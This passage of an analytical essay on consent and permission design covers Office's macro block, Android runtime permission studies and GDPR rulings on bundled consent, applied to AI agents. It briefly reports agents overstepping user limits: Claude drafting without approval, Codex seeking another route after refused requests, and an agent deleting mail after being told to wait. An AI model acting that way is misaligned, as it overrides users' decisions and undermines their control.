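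Training didn't solve the problem either. The company showed half of the employees an optional educational page whenever they made a mistake. That half went on to take 27% more dangerous actions than the other half. In a questionnaire, many of those who remembered the page said that it had made them feel safe or that the company was protecting them from bad emails.

### How the 2022 block works

Microsoft announced the block on 7 February 2022. Its product manager Kellie Eickmeyer said in a statement quoted by the technology news site Thurrott that attackers sent macros to people "who unknowingly enable them". Microsoft therefore acknowledged that many of the clicks that enabled these macros were not informed.

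The block relies on the *Mark of the Web*, a hidden label that Windows attaches to files from the internet, such as downloads and email attachments. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes what happens when someone opens a marked file that contains macros:

1. If the file is in a trusted location, or carries a digital signature from a publisher the computer already trusts, Office runs the macros.
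2. If an administrator has set a policy for such files, Office follows it.
3. If there is no policy and the reader clicked "Enable Content" on this file before the change, Office runs the macros.
4. In all other cases, Office blocks the macros and shows a "Security Risk" banner. It has a "Learn More" button but no button to enable them.

A reader who still wants to run the macros has to find the file in Windows, open its properties and tick "Unblock", which removes the mark. These steps take place outside the document the attacker designed. An attacker can still write instructions for removing the mark, but they are longer and harder to pass off as a normal part of reading an invoice.

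The extra effort makes accidental approval less likely, but doesn't ensure that the reader understands the risk. The "Learn More" page, Microsoft's *A potentially dangerous macro has been blocked*, helps more. It warns about common pretexts, such as a spreadsheet for cancelling an order, and says that "you don't need macros just to read a document in Word". But few people are likely to open it, judging by how rarely Chrome users click the help link in certificate warnings.

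The same page offers an easier way around the block: saving an emailed file to OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service, before opening it. Files that OneDrive copies to a computer don't carry the mark, so by default Office shows the old warning with its one-click button. Someone who saves all her attachments there can lose the new protection without knowing it. In O'Neill's terms, her consent to storing a file online doesn't extend to weakening a check on its code.

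### Rollback and resumption

| Date | What Microsoft did |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2022 | Announced the block |
| 12 April 2022 | Began releasing it to preview users |
| 6 June 2022 | Scheduled release to the Current Channel, the default for subscribers |
| 30 June 2022 | Withdrew it from the Current Channel |
| 20 July 2022 | Announced that it would resume |
| 27 July 2022 | Began releasing it to the Current Channel again |
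| 11 October 2022 | Extended it to the first corporate update channels |
| 10 January 2023 | Extended it to the slowest corporate channel |

Microsoft reversed the block on 30 June, according to OSnews, but gave no notice at the time. A customer noticed that the block had gone and asked about it. On 6 July, a Microsoft employee replied, attributing the rollback to "feedback received" and apologising that it had begun before any announcement (The Hacker News, 2022).

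The feedback came mostly from people for whom the block was a serious obstacle. At akountourides's firm, three colleagues each tried to register the company as a trusted publisher, and each ran into a different problem that Microsoft's instructions didn't mention. Before the block, clients only had to click "Enable Content". Ducklin reports that the block also affected organisations that shared files through cloud services, including Microsoft's own, because Office treated those services' servers as part of the internet unless someone had marked them as trusted.

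The rollback angered others. The Stack's *Microsoft backtracks on change to block Office macros, despite security concerns* quotes Vince Hardwick, a developer who objected to Microsoft's decision to "just flip a switch without telling anybody". When Microsoft reversed the change, he had just paid for a certificate to sign his macros, and his customers were working again. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the reversal a terrible idea because attackers had often used macros against civil society groups.

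Microsoft described the rollback as temporary and said it would make the feature easier to use. When it resumed the rollout on 20 July, its notice to administrators announced one improvement, clearer documentation, for example on files stored on a network (Microsoft, 2022). Office Watch's *Inside the Office VBA/Mark of the Web changes* found that Microsoft had added about a thousand words, mostly a table of ways to get past the block. It reasonably argues that Microsoft could have published these while leaving the protection on. Better instructions would have helped akountourides's colleagues, but each client would still have had more to do than before.

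### Did the block reduce macro attacks?

The best-known figures come from *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, in which the email security company Proofpoint compared campaigns that its researchers had analysed by hand. A container is a file that holds other files, such as a ZIP archive or an ISO disk image. A shortcut file can start another program when someone opens it.

| Used in attack campaigns | Change, October 2021 to June 2022 |
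|---|---|
| Macros | about −66% |
| Containers and shortcuts together | nearly +175% |
| ISO disk images | over +150% |
| Shortcuts | +1,675% |

The increase in shortcuts probably started from a very small number. A rise from 4 campaigns to 71, for example, would produce the same percentage.

The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* (2022) reported these figures, but its headline is wrong about the timing. Preview users didn't get the block until April, and ordinary subscribers had it for at most a few weeks in June before Microsoft withdrew it. The block couldn't stop many macros until most of the period had passed, so it can't directly explain most of the fall.

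Proofpoint attributes the change to Microsoft's announcements, which gave attackers time to prepare. The timing partly supports this. At least ten groups began using shortcuts after February 2022, and more than half of the 15 groups that used ISO files started after January. Changes in late 2021 can't have been a response to the February announcement, but Microsoft had announced in October 2021 that it would disable XL4 macros, an older kind used in Excel. Proofpoint's total includes these along with the newer kind.

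A single large group can also move the figures a great deal. XL4 use jumped in March, probably because the criminals behind the Emotet malware sent more email that month. Attackers also put macro documents inside containers, so some may have kept using macros and changed only how they delivered them. The shift had also started earlier, since some groups were already using ISO files in 2019.

A later measurement by Sophos includes the first weeks after the general release. Wixey's *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images* reports that detections of common Office files trended downwards from April to September 2022, while detections of disk images trended upwards and peaked in July. The results for archives were mixed, and Wixey says it is "hard to say" whether attackers were using them to replace Office files. These figures are not directly comparable with Proofpoint's, because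 detections depend on what Sophos's products recognise.

Microsoft's announcements probably caused a substantial part of the decline, because attackers had good reason to expect fewer clicks and several groups changed methods soon afterwards. But Proofpoint and Sophos counted attacks, not infected computers, so their data don't measure how many people the block protected. A better test would have compared infections at companies that received the block in July 2022 with infections at companies that waited until January 2023, though attackers who had already abandoned macros would have made any difference harder to detect.

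Attackers used containers partly because files extracted from them could lose the mark. When Wixey downloaded an archive made with the popular program 7-Zip, the archive carried the mark, but the Word document extracted from it did not. Office would then show the old warning, and one click would again run the macros. Several other programs pass the mark on, and 7-Zip added an option to do so in 2022 but left it off by default. Shortcuts avoid the macro warning. Both methods often require more steps from the attacker, which gives security software more chances to intervene.

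### Who decides now

Before 2022, readers had to judge a document largely by its contents, which an attacker could invent. Office now relies first on where the file came from. Visual Studio Code relies on its users to know where a project came from, whereas Office can partly determine a downloaded file's origin from the Mark of the Web, without involving the user.

A file's origin is only a rough guide to its safety. The block stops macros in a harmless report from a supplier, but an infected spreadsheet from a colleague may carry no mark if it arrives through a shared OneDrive folder. Microsoft still applies the block only on Windows, though it added Publisher in 2023 and Project in 2024.

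Administrators have also gained more control over whether readers can run macros. Office once let macros run in a trusted document even if an administrator had set a policy to block them. Microsoft reversed this so that the administrator's choice to block "will now always take precedence", as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft will change how Office handles Trusted Documents to improve security*. Some versions sold without a subscription, such as Office 2019, still check first whether the reader has already clicked to trust the document. Companies can now restrict macros to approved locations, and an employee who opens a file from anywhere else sees a message that her administrator has restricted macros.

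This seems justified for companies, because an employee who enables a malicious macro can expose her colleagues and customers as well as herself, and she can't consent for them. Home users have no administrator to decide for them, but they can still unblock a file. Most of them lose only the ability to enable macros with a single click, and Microsoft says everyday reading and editing don't require macros.

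Most of the burden of the new rule falls on people who depend on macros. By Faden and Beauchamp's standard, the rule reduces uninformed consent but also hinders some genuine consent, including that of clients who know akountourides's firm and want its reports to work. The rule can be especially awkward for small businesses, because Microsoft offers its central macro policies only with its enterprise plan.

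akountourides proposed keeping the one-click button for macros with a digital signature. This would have spared honest firms much of the trouble and made attackers obtain certificates. But a signature identifies a publisher without showing what the code does, as with ActiveX, and a reader who believed a false error message might well have clicked the button anyway.

The extra effort can also push people towards broader grants. In *Timeline for VBA Macros Blocked by Default in Microsoft Office*, Wolfe (2022) suspected that many users would make their whole Downloads folder a trusted location. Macros in any file they later downloaded there would then run without even the old warning. Wolfe gives no figures, but programmers have similarly allowed every Python command so that they wouldn't have to approve one script. Wolfe expected that within a year Microsoft would forbid users from trusting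 the Downloads folder. Microsoft's manual mentions no such ban, and users can still choose their own trusted locations unless an administrator prevents it.

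## Phone permissions before and after the single install-time grant

Microsoft made Office safer by taking a decision away from people reading documents. Google instead gave users of Android, its phone operating system, several decisions about each app in place of one. Until 2015, anyone installing an Android app had to accept every permission it listed or do without the app. Android 6 let people answer the sensitive requests separately, and later versions added permissions that expire. Researchers ran field studies before and after the change, so Android offers unusually good evidence of what people do when a vendor splits up a bundled grant.

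### Accept everything or cancel

An Android app runs in a sandbox and needs permission to use most things outside it, such as the camera or the contact list. Early versions of Android relied on *install-time permissions*, which the user granted before running the app. The developer listed the permissions in a file inside the app, and Google's store showed them on the last page before installation, grouped under large headings such as "Your personal information". Each permission had a short label, and tapping it opened more detail. Google asked at this point because it expected that people who saw too many prompts would start agreeing to all of them.

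This list named the powers an app would get, which the ActiveX prompt never did, but few people read it. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reported a survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The laboratory participants installed an app on their own phones, without knowing that the researchers were interested in security. Of the 24 whose attention the researchers could judge, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about them but didn't look, and ten had never noticed them, including two who thought the page contained legal terms.

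Understanding was worse, with only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answering all three questions they were asked about what particular permissions allow. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, and about half of the answers were partly right. The laboratory participants had an easier question, whether an app they had recently used could send text messages without their knowledge. Only 9 of 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing.

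The headings caused some of the confusion. The permission to make phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as thought it let an app place calls. People also couldn't tell what a permission didn't cover. A person can only know that "full Internet access" excludes text messages if they know that texting has its own permission, and Android 2.2 had 134 permissions. Even a participant with some experience writing Android apps got this wrong.

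Researchers had already suggested letting people accept or refuse each permission separately. Felt and colleagues advised against this until understanding improved, because people who don't understand individual permissions would face a more complicated screen without gaining real control. This is a serious objection to any kind of unbundling, and the later field studies partly test it.

### What apps did after installation

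An install-time list shows what an app may use, but not when. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) tracked when apps used their permissions by lending modified phones to 36 people, who used them as their own for a week. The phones recorded 27 million uses, more than 100,000 per person per day. In 75% of cases the person had no sign that the app was running, and in 60% the screen was off.

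Many of these uses were harmless, such as checking whether the phone was online. But apps also read locations, text messages or browsing history, or sent a text, about 5,100 times per person per day (once every 17 seconds). Android displayed an icon when an app used the GPS sensor, but apps usually found the phone's location in other ways, so the icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests.

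At the end of the week, the researchers told participants about specific times an app had used a sensitive permission, and asked whether they would have prevented it. If the phone had been in use at the time, they also showed a screenshot from that moment.

| When the app used the permission | Occasions | Would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Phone in use, app visible or otherwise noticeable | 243 | 29% |
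| Phone in use, app out of sight | 180 | 43% |
| Screen off | 250 | 50% |

Thirty of the 36 participants would have prevented at least one use of their data. Participants would have prevented 35% of the 423 uses that occurred while the phone was in use. In about half of those cases, they didn't see why the app needed the data. One wrote, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am."

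These answers probably overstate what people would refuse in practice, because saying no in a survey has no consequences, and participants may have been wrong about what an app needed. The pattern of answers is more informative than the totals. Wijesekera and colleagues tried to predict the answers given for times when the phone was in use. Their best model took account of the person, the app and whether the app was visible. Adding the kind of permission, which was the main information in the install-time list, did not improve the model.

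O'Neill's account explains why this matters for scope. Someone may agree to an app reading her location while she looks for the nearest bus stop, but object to it doing so all night. An install-time grant covers both, and she agrees to it before she has any particular use in mind. Asking her every 17 seconds is no solution, but the researchers also doubted that asking once, at first use, would be enough, because a person who says yes at a suitable moment may be surprised by what the app does later.

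### Permissions at the time of use

Android 6 nevertheless adopted roughly that design, which iPhones already had. A *run-time permission* is one that the app requests while it is running. Android Developers' *Request runtime permissions*, Google's guide for people who write apps, describes the process:

1. The developer still declares the permissions in a file. Android grants the less sensitive ones automatically.
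2. The app waits until the user starts a feature that needs a sensitive permission, then checks whether she has already granted it.
3. If she hasn't, the app can first explain in its own words why it needs the permission.
4. Android shows a dialog, which the app can't alter. It names the permission but not the reason.
5. If she refuses, the app should carry on without that feature and show her what no longer works.

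Since Android 11, an app can't show the dialog for a permission again after the user has refused it twice. The guide also tells developers not to send users to the phone's settings to try to change their minds.

Google then narrowed when a permission applies and how long it lasts. Before Android 10, an app allowed to read the phone's location could also read it in the background, which now requires a separate permission. Android 11 added an "Only this time" option for location, microphone and camera, according to Android Developers. CommonsWare's *Dangerous Permissions* explains that this permission lasts only until the app leaves the foreground.

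Android 11 can also remove permissions from apps the user has stopped opening. Visontay and Jiang (2021), who worked on the feature at Google, point out that people with dozens of apps find it hard to keep track of what they have granted. Google planned to extend the feature to phones running Android 6 to 10 from December 2021 (Android Developers Blog, 2021).

Automatic removal seems close to what people do when they revoke permissions themselves. Prange, Knierim and colleagues (2024), in *I do (not) need that Feature!*, studied 132 Android users and found that they often withdrew several permissions in a short time, mostly from apps they rarely used or where the permission wasn't essential. But automatic removal doesn't affect an app that someone opens every day, which has the most opportunity to collect data about them.

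### What people did with separate choices

Two field studies examined the permission decisions people made on their own phones. *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) followed 157 people in the United States for six weeks. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,719 people in ten countries and regions for 30 days each. Both used an app that recorded each decision and often asked for the reasons straight afterwards.

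People refused 16% of permission requests in the first study and 16.7% in the second. In the first study, 49% of participants refused at least once. Under the single install-time grant, they would have had to accept the unwanted permission or give up the app.

| Reason (people could give several) | 157 people, US | 1,719 people, ten countries and regions |
|---|---|---|
| **Refused:** the app shouldn't need this | 41% | 23% |
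| **Refused:** I can grant it later | 40% | 27% |
| **Refused:** I don't use that feature | 35% | 25% |
| **Granted:** I want a feature that needs this | 68% | 37% |
| **Granted:** I trust the developer | 32% | 23% |
| **Granted:** the app won't work otherwise | 24% | 25% |

These rates also give a rough idea of how often a list of permissions included one the user would have refused, which installation counts could not reveal. Android apps listed four permissions at installation on average. If people would refuse each one 16% of the time, and their answers were independent, about half of four-permission lists would include at least one the user didn't want. The true share is probably lower, because refusals cluster in the same people and the old lists included milder permissions.

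The reasons partly answer Felt's objection. Most people asked themselves whether a feature they wanted needed the data, and they can often judge that without knowing everything the permission allows. Refusing was also easier because many people knew they could say yes later.

Context also helped. Cao and colleagues asked people who had just installed an app which permissions they thought it needed. During the study, the apps never requested most of the permissions people named. After seeing a real request, people said they had expected it 72% of the time, though that is easy to say in hindsight. They refused 27% of the requests they hadn't expected and 12% of those they had, so they still accepted nearly three-quarters of the unexpected ones.

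Many of the grants were still poorly informed. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, which combined the settings of 4,636 users with interviews and surveys, found several common misunderstandings under the run-time design. In the US study, when people were asked straight after granting a permission, they said they minded doing so 10% of the time. At the end, the researchers asked how comfortable participants would be with an app having certain data, without mentioning that it already had their permission. In 29% of cases, they said "not at all comfortable". The two figures cover different sets of grants, since the second includes apps installed before the study. The later question was also more concrete. For example, it described access to "storage" as access to the pictures on the phone, and some people may not have realised that storage included their pictures.

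Cao and colleagues found that people would have preferred a temporary grant in 24% of the cases where they granted a permission. Those with Android 10 limited two-thirds of their location grants to when the app was in use. Many people who had accepted permanent access under earlier versions might therefore have chosen more limited access if Android had offered it.

### Apps that restore the bundle

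Asking for each permission separately helps only if the app still works when the user refuses one. If an app closes whenever a user denies access to her contacts, she must grant access or give up the app, as before Android 6, and she has more dialogs to answer. Google's guide advises developers against this, but Android's permission dialog can't ensure that an app stays useful after a refusal.

About a quarter of grants in both studies came from people who thought the app wouldn't work otherwise. Some were surely right, since a navigation app needs the phone's location. Neither study tested how many were wrong, or how many apps withheld features that didn't need the data. AppFence, an older experimental system, let people deny data to apps or supply false data. Wijesekera and colleagues note that this broke some function in a third of the apps tested. Developers then had little reason to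 prepare for refusals, so the share may be lower now.

One way around the problem is to give the app less precise data. *SmarPer* (2017) describes an experimental permission manager with an "obfuscate" option that gave apps partial information. People chose it in almost a third of their decisions, and 73% found it useful. A weather app can work with a rough location, but it is harder to see how a text message could be made less precise.

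Explanations can also steer people towards agreeing, but the refusal rates published in the larger field study don't show that they did. People refused 7.1% of requests that came with an explanation from the app and 15.4% of those without one, but much of the difference may come from how the researchers counted. Some apps show their own screen first, with a "Not now" button, and never trigger Android's dialog if the user presses it. The study found 540 refusals of this kind in English alone and left them out of its rates, which covered 1,804 explanations that led to a decision in Android's dialog. Adding the 540 would raise the refusal rate for explained requests to roughly 28%, well above the rate for unexplained ones. The explanations may still have helped people decide, whether or not they made people more willing to agree.

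Unbundling added fewer prompts than Google had once feared. Participants in the larger study made about 21 permission decisions each in 30 days, and those in the US study made about 17 in six weeks. Both rates are below one a day because Android normally remembers the answer. But that answer then covers later uses in other circumstances. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) proposes using a model to detect when the circumstances have changed, and asking again only then. Bonné and colleagues report that in a study of 131 people, the model matched people's preferences far better than asking only at first use.

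### What carries over to agents

Several parts of the Android design would suit agents. An agent can ask for access when a task first requires it and the user has a particular purpose in mind, as Claude Code does before reading a file outside the project. Temporary permission suits agents even better than phone apps, because a task given to an agent usually has an end. With temporary permission, reopening an old Claude Cowork session would not restore its access to a folder. The distinction between foreground and background also matters, because an agent working overnight is much like an app running with the screen off, which is when participants objected most.

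Another advantage of Android is that the operating system, not the app, displays the permission dialog and enforces the user's answer. Many agent vendors write the agent, the dialog and the code that enforces the answer. When Claude created a draft without asking under the "Needs approval" setting, nothing outside Anthropic's own product was there to stop it.

The list of permissions is much harder to copy for agents. A developer writes an app's code before anyone installs it, so can declare in advance what it will need. An agent chooses its steps as it works, partly based on what it reads. Its vendor could list broad powers such as "run commands", but on a programmer's computer that one permission includes most of the others. Narrower permissions would mean more requests, and a coding agent can already make more requests in an hour than these phone users answered in a month.

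People would also lose the test they relied on most, which was whether a request fit the app's purpose. They knew what an alarm clock does, so they could see that it had no use for their location. A general assistant might need nearly anything for some task, so an unnecessary request is less likely to look strange.

Refusal is also less certain to work with an agent. An app denied the camera normally just loses a feature, but an agent denied a command may look for another way to get the same result, as Codex did after a user rejected several of its requests. Phone apps could sometimes get around a limit too. In 2014, an app could infer someone's location from the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks. But a developer had to think of that workaround and code it into the app, whereas an agent can find one during the task.

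## European law on consent required as a condition of service

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, sets out what counts as consent to the use of personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Companies seeking that consent therefore have less freedom than Google had in deciding when Android would stop asking people to accept everything at once. The GDPR also addresses services that require people to agree to something the service doesn't need. It is probably European law's closest equivalent to a rule on bundled grants, although it covers only personal data.

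### What counts as consent

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action, so failing to object is not consent. Other articles add detail, as do the recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start of the Regulation. ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals* notes that the articles are binding and the recitals explain the intent behind them. National regulators agree on common interpretations through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), whose *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024) applies the rules to services that require consent. Together, these texts cover all five tests for a trust grant.

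| Test | Requirement for valid consent |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | The person knows at least who is responsible for the processing and what it is for (Recital 42) |
| Understanding | The company makes sure users understand what it will do with their data (EDPB) |
| Voluntariness | The person has a genuine choice and can refuse or withdraw without detriment (Recital 42) |
| Specific scope | The consent covers one or more specific purposes (Article 6) |
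| Revocation | Withdrawing consent is as easy as giving it, though earlier processing stays lawful (Article 7) |

Under Article 7(4) of the GDPR, anyone judging whether consent was free must take "utmost account" of whether a service requires consent to data processing that it doesn't need. Recital 43, which activeMind.legal reproduces, goes further and presumes that such consent is not free. It presumes the same when a company asks for a single consent to several kinds of processing when it should have asked separately. Neither provision bans these practices outright, but the company has to prove that the consent was valid.

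Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data. A company can also rely on a contract with the person, if it needs the data to do what it promised, or on its own "legitimate interests", if the person's interests don't outweigh them. Companies have good reason to rely on the contract for as many uses of data as they can, because a customer can withdraw her consent to one use and keep the service, but she can't cancel one clause of a contract. How many uses the contract can justify depends on what the service needs.

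### What Facebook needed

In February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, ruled against Meta over data that Meta collected on Facebook users from its other services and from outside websites and apps, and linked to their Facebook accounts. The authority found that users had not validly consented. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Ireland's data protection authority later decided that Meta did not have to rely on consent for processing under its terms of service.

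The CJEU, the EU's highest court, set a much stricter test in July 2023, in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*. A company can rely on a contract to justify processing personal data only if the processing is "objectively indispensable" for a purpose integral to what it promised the user. It must show that it couldn't provide the main subject of the contract without the processing, and that no workable, less intrusive alternative exists. Mentioning the processing in the contract or showing that it is useful isn't enough. If a contract covers several services that could run separately, the test applies to each one, so a company can't make processing necessary by combining services in one contract.

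The Court considered two arguments for treating Meta's processing as part of the contract. The first was that Facebook offers personalised content. The Court accepted that users find this useful but thought Meta could offer the social network without it. The second was that people can move smoothly between Meta's services. The Court found that Facebook did not appear to need data from the other services, because people can use Facebook without joining them. It left the final check on both points to the German court.

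The Court also considered whether Meta could rely on legitimate interests. Network security is a legitimate interest, but the German court would have to check whether it required data from outside Facebook. Meta could not rely on its interest in personalised advertising, even though advertising pays for the free service, because users can't reasonably expect Meta to use their data this way without their consent. The Court doubted that improving the product could justify such extensive tracking, but didn't rule it out.

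Meta therefore had to rely on consent. The Court held that a dominant company can still obtain valid consent, but that dominance is "an important factor" in deciding whether users gave it freely, according to the ruling's text in *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, published by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). Users must also be able to refuse processing that the service doesn't need and still use the service. The Court said Meta should offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

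The legal scholar Barczentewicz, in *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case*, objects to the narrow reading of "necessary" that European regulators had already adopted. He argues that a service faces economic limits as well as technical ones, and that nobody has shown that advertising without personal profiles could support a social network at scale. He has a fair point about the word, since an alternative that bankrupts the provider is hardly workable. But the Court's remark about a fee largely answers the objection, because a company that loses advertising revenue when users refuse can charge them instead, which leaves the dispute over how much it may charge.

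### "Consent or pay"

In November 2023, Meta acted on the Court's suggestion by letting people in the EU choose between consenting to personalised advertising on Facebook and Instagram and paying a monthly subscription for a version without advertisements. Meta had a respectable legal argument for this, since the IAPP had also read the judgment as appearing to endorse such a choice.

The EDPB disagreed in an April 2024 opinion requested by the Dutch, Norwegian and Hamburg authorities. It accepted that the judgment doesn't prohibit "consent or pay" in principle, but concluded that large online platforms offering only these two options will not obtain valid consent in most cases. The Court's remark mainly concerned conditional consent, and a company that offers an equivalent alternative can still fail the other tests.

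Much of the opinion concerns what people lose by refusing both options. A social network may hold years of someone's photographs, messages and contacts, and their friends won't all move to another network with them. The EDPB is especially wary of platforms that attracted users with a free service and then began to charge. It also rejects the argument that people can go to a competitor, since their freedom would then depend on what other companies offer. This goes further than Wertheimer and Miller, who hold that an offer of a benefit can't coerce. The EDPB treats losing a service people have come to depend on as a detriment, even if nobody owed it to them.

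The size of the fee can determine whether a user consents to tracking. Suppose a service is worth 100 to her, the data it needs carries an expected loss of 15, and tracking for advertising carries a further expected loss of 60. As in the renaming example, she keeps 85 without the tracking and 25 with it. If the company charges 50 for the untracked version, she pays, because she still keeps 35, which is more than 25. If it charges 70, paying would leave her with only 15, so she consents to the tracking even though she dislikes it as much as before.

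The EDPB says companies may set their own prices, and it names no maximum, but they must be able to show that the fee doesn't push people into consenting. It recommends a third option, a free version with advertising that uses little or no personal data, such as ads matched to the page or to topics the user has picked. Platforms have no general duty to offer their services without charge, but one that offers this option will find it much easier to prove that consent was freely given.

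Under the opinion, a platform also can't describe only the benefit of the processing, such as a more personalised experience, if it will also build a profile of the user. Office's "Enable Content" button similarly described only the benefit of clicking it. The platform can't ask for a single consent to cover personalising content, choosing advertisements, improving the service and measuring its audience.

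The European Commission then acted under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which applies to large platforms it has designated as "gatekeepers". These companies need consent to combine a user's personal data across services, and must offer anyone who refuses a less personalised but equivalent alternative. In April 2025 the Commission announced in *Commission finds Apple and Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025) that it had fined Meta €200 million for not giving users this choice. A paid version without advertisements wasn't enough, because users also had to have the option of a service that uses less of their data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025).

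Barczentewicz points out in *A First Take on the European Commission's DMA Decision Against Meta* that the fine covered only March to November 2024. By then Meta had added a free option with "less personalised ads". The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) objected that this option came late in the sequence of screens, that the wording was not neutral, and that the design suggested people could ignore the later steps. If most people never reach this third option, it does little to make their consent voluntary.

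Meta asked the EU's General Court in July 2025 to annul the decision, according to Gupta in *Meta's €200M DMA fine over 'pay or consent'*. That month the Commission told Meta that its revised model needed more work, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Faces New EU Tech Antitrust Clash After €200 Million Fine* (2025). The Commission had already warned of possible daily fines, RTÉ reported. In December Meta committed to giving users a choice, from January 2026, between sharing all their data for fully personalised advertising and sharing less for advertising with more limited personalisation. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) called this the first such choice on Meta's social networks. BEUC, however, described the changes Meta made under threat of daily fines as minor.

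### A mail agent that also keeps the mail

Suppose a vendor offers an agent that answers a user's email. The button that connects her mailbox also lets the vendor keep her messages and use them to improve its models and choose advertisements. The Court has considered a social network rather than an agent, but its test distinguishes between these requests fairly clearly.

| What the vendor wants to do | Likely legal ground |
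|---|---|
| Read a new message and draft a reply | Contract |
| Search older mail for a fact the reply needs | Contract, if a narrower search wouldn't work |
| Remember her preferences for later sessions | Contract, if lasting memory is part of what she asked for; otherwise probably consent |
| Keep her messages to improve its models | Separate consent, or possibly legitimate interests |
| Use her messages to choose advertisements | Separate consent |

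An agent has to read a message to answer it, so the vendor doesn't need to present that as a choice. But the agent can answer mail whether or not the vendor keeps a copy to train its models. The Court held that being useful is not enough, so training is not necessary merely because better models will write better replies. Suppose the vendor refuses to connect a user's mailbox unless she agrees to the training. Under Recital 43, her consent is then presumed not to be free. She should be able to refuse the training and the advertising separately, and still have her mail answered.

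It is less certain whether the vendor could charge her for refusing. The EDPB confined its opinion to behavioural advertising on large platforms. The general tests still apply to a small company with a new product, but its customers have not stored years of photographs with it, so it could more easily show that someone who dislikes the price can leave without losing much. The vendor of an assistant that has managed a person's correspondence for five years would be closer to Facebook's position, because that person would lose more by leaving.

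Sensitive data complicates even the first row of the table. The GDPR has stricter rules for data on matters such as health, religion and political opinions, and most mailboxes contain some. In the Meta case, the Court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them when collecting them, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is an exception but needing the data for a contract is not, so the vendor may need the user's explicit consent just to read her mail. She would lose the agent if she refused, but this would not count against the vendor under Article 7(4), because the agent can't work without reading the messages.

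A vendor's use of messages from the user's correspondents is harder to justify, because the contract ground applies only to parties to the contract. If a friend writes to the user, the user probably breaks no rule by showing the letter to an agent, since the GDPR exempts an individual's purely personal activities. That exemption doesn't protect a vendor that keeps the letter for its own purposes. The vendor would have to rely on legitimate interests, which depend partly on what the friend could reasonably expect, and the friend would hardly expect a company to train a model on the letter. If the letter describes the friend's illness, it is hard to see which exception to the GDPR's ban on processing health data would let the vendor keep it.

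### Guidance on agents and a proposed change

Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) published detailed guidance on agents on 18 February 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026). The guidance, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), addresses organisations that use agents to handle personal data. It excludes domestic use, so it doesn't directly cover someone who connects an agent to her own mailbox, but its reasoning still helps to distinguish one request from another.

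The AEPD first asks whether the agent adds any processing. If an organisation has an agent arrange travel in place of a clerk, and the agent consults the same services, the organisation needs no new legal ground, but any additional processing needs its own legal ground. The guidance gives the example of an agent that handles complaints and stores past cases to improve its future answers. The organisation has to consider whether the agent's memory really needs to include earlier customers' personal data, and what legal ground it has for using one customer's data when answering another.

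Where an organisation relies on consent, the AEPD suggests letting people give it separately for different kinds of data, processing and recipients, and change or withdraw it at any time. Such controls resemble Android's separate permissions more than a single connect button. They would be difficult to build because an agent may pass information through several companies' services during one task, and a withdrawal would have to reach all of them.

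The AEPD's guidance also limits some designs even when people have consented. It adapts a security principle called the "Rule of 2", under which an agent should not combine all three of the following without safeguards: processing material from uncontrolled sources, access to sensitive information, and taking action automatically. For example, an organisation should not allow an email agent that accepts any incoming message, has unrestricted access to sensitive data and sends replies on its own. The EDPB similarly says that a company that obtains consent must still collect only the data it needs.

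In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to EU digital law, known as the Digital Omnibus, that could reduce the role of consent in AI training. The draft would allow companies to rely on legitimate interests, where appropriate, to process the personal data they need to develop and operate AI systems. They would still have to weigh people's interests and give them an unconditional right to object. The mail agent's vendor would have a better case for using messages to improve its models without asking first, and the user would have to find out about it and object. Her silence still wouldn't count as consent in law, but the vendor wouldn't need consent if it relied on legitimate interests.

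### Commands and deleted files

The GDPR governs how personal data is processed, which is only part of what people authorise when they trust an agent. A programmer who asks an agent to rename variables may have colleagues' names and addresses in the project, and the vendor needs a legal ground for processing those. But the GDPR has no general rule on whether she validly agreed to let a stranger's scripts run on her computer. A vendor could fully explain every use of her personal data without saying in its trust dialog that programs in the project will run.

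The GDPR applies when an agent deletes personal data, because it counts erasure as processing. An organisation whose agent deletes a customer's record may therefore have broken the rules on keeping data secure. Those rules don't cover the deletion of source code that contains no personal data, even though the loss may be much greater. A valid legal ground for reading Summer Yue's mail also would not have shown that her agent was entitled to delete it after she had told it to wait. Contract and liability law would have to settle who pays for such a mistake, just as the American courts in *Amazon v. Perplexity* used hacking law to decide whether an agent could enter an online shop.

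## Designs that let an agent work with a narrower grant

European data protection law does little to restrict the commands an agent runs, so a user's safety depends largely on how much power the tool requests. Researchers were working on ways for software to request less long before agents appeared, and one of their best ideas needs no permission prompt.

### Permission from the user's own act

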